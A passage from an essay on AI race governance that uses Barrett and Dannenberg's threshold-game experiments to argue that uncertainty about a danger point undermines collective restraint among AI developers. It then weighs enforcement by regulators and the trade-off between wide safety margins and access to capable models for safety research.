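Uncertainty about the danger point also makes it harder for several developers to stay below it together. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012) studied the same problem for climate change in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*. Ten players each had ten chips that cost 10 cents to give to a common pool and ten that cost one euro, and chose how many to give. Every chip in the pool paid 5 cents to every player, but if the pool fell short of a threshold, every player lost 15 euros. Before playing, they could propose a target and make pledges, but neither was binding.

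Most groups reached the threshold when everyone knew it was 150 chips, but cooperation collapsed when it could be anywhere from 100 to 200. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not have this effect.

This happens because one more chip is worth much less to its giver when the threshold is uncertain. If the threshold is certainly 150 and the pool stands at 149, one more chip saves its giver 15 euros. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of 100 chips, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to the giver, or 20 cents with the ordinary payment, while an expensive chip costs a euro. The same chip is worth two euros to all ten players together, so everyone would be better off if all of them gave, even though each player saves money by holding back.

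In *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg tried narrower ranges. They found a dividing line, with players often avoiding disaster when the uncertainty was below it and almost never when it was above. With the payoffs from the first experiment, giving an expensive chip pays for itself once

15/*w* + 0.05 > 1,

where *w* is the width of the range, so the line is at about 16 chips. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 50 would raise the value of a chip to its giver only from 20 cents to 35, which is still far too little. By the same logic, research that halved the uncertainty in *D* could move the best hold point by nine months and still leave competing companies unwilling to respect it.

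In the game, all the players' chips are added together, but in a race between AI companies, one dangerous model may be enough for a catastrophe. The leaders' decisions to hold therefore matter most, and a company near the back lowers the risk very little by holding. Far fewer than ten companies are at the frontier, which should make agreement easier, but each has more to gain from breaking an agreement than a volunteer playing for a few euros.

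Governments could get round the problem by heavily fining companies that pass an exact, published hold point, or by cutting off their supply of chips. Companies would then know where the penalty applies, even though the danger point would remain just as uncertain. This only works if inspectors can measure capability well enough to tell who has passed the hold point, so good tests may help more with enforcing a hold than with deciding where to put it.

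### What a very wide margin costs

People hold partly to use the best available models for safety work, and a margin of two years or more could leave them with models too weak to help. It would also leave defenders with weaker tools. Amodei expects AI systems, if pointed in the right direction, to be among the best tools against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. He also rejects the comparison of AI development to rolling dice with fixed odds, because the choices of developers and governments change the size of the risk. In the formula, his view implies that *D* can move, and that people may need capable models to move it.

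The strength of this objection depends on how much better the models at the higher hold would be. The 20% hold, for example, is ten months of progress above the 5% hold. Suppose each hold lasts a year, and resuming development afterwards carries a 40% risk of catastrophe if nobody has done any safety work. Suppose also that each month of safety work, at the speed the lower hold's models allow, removes 5% of the remaining risk.

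At the lower hold, 12 months of work cut the later risk from 40% to 22%, and the 5% risk of the hold itself brings the total to about 26%. If better models make research 1.5 times as fast at the higher hold, researchers do 18 months' worth of work in that time and cut the later risk to 16%, but the 20% risk of the hold itself brings the total to 33%. For the higher hold to have the lower total risk, safety research would have to go nearly three times as fast there as at the lower hold.

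That condition is hard for ten months of progress to meet, especially now that Claude agents can do well-defined safety research. It might have been easier to meet in 2023, because models were of so little use to researchers that a better one could have made a large difference. The objection is much stronger against the widest margins. A 1% risk with fat tails requires going back 33 months, which would return researchers to the models of early 2024, and those could do very little of this work.

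Developers could also set successive limits of the kind Pachocki proposed and Kaplan discussed, starting with a wide margin, then studying the systems they have and recalculating before going further. If a year of research halved the uncertainty in *D* and left the best estimate unchanged, the 5% hold in the example would rise from three months behind the starting frontier to six months ahead. If the research showed that the danger was closer than expected, the wide initial margin would make it less likely that the developer had already reached it.
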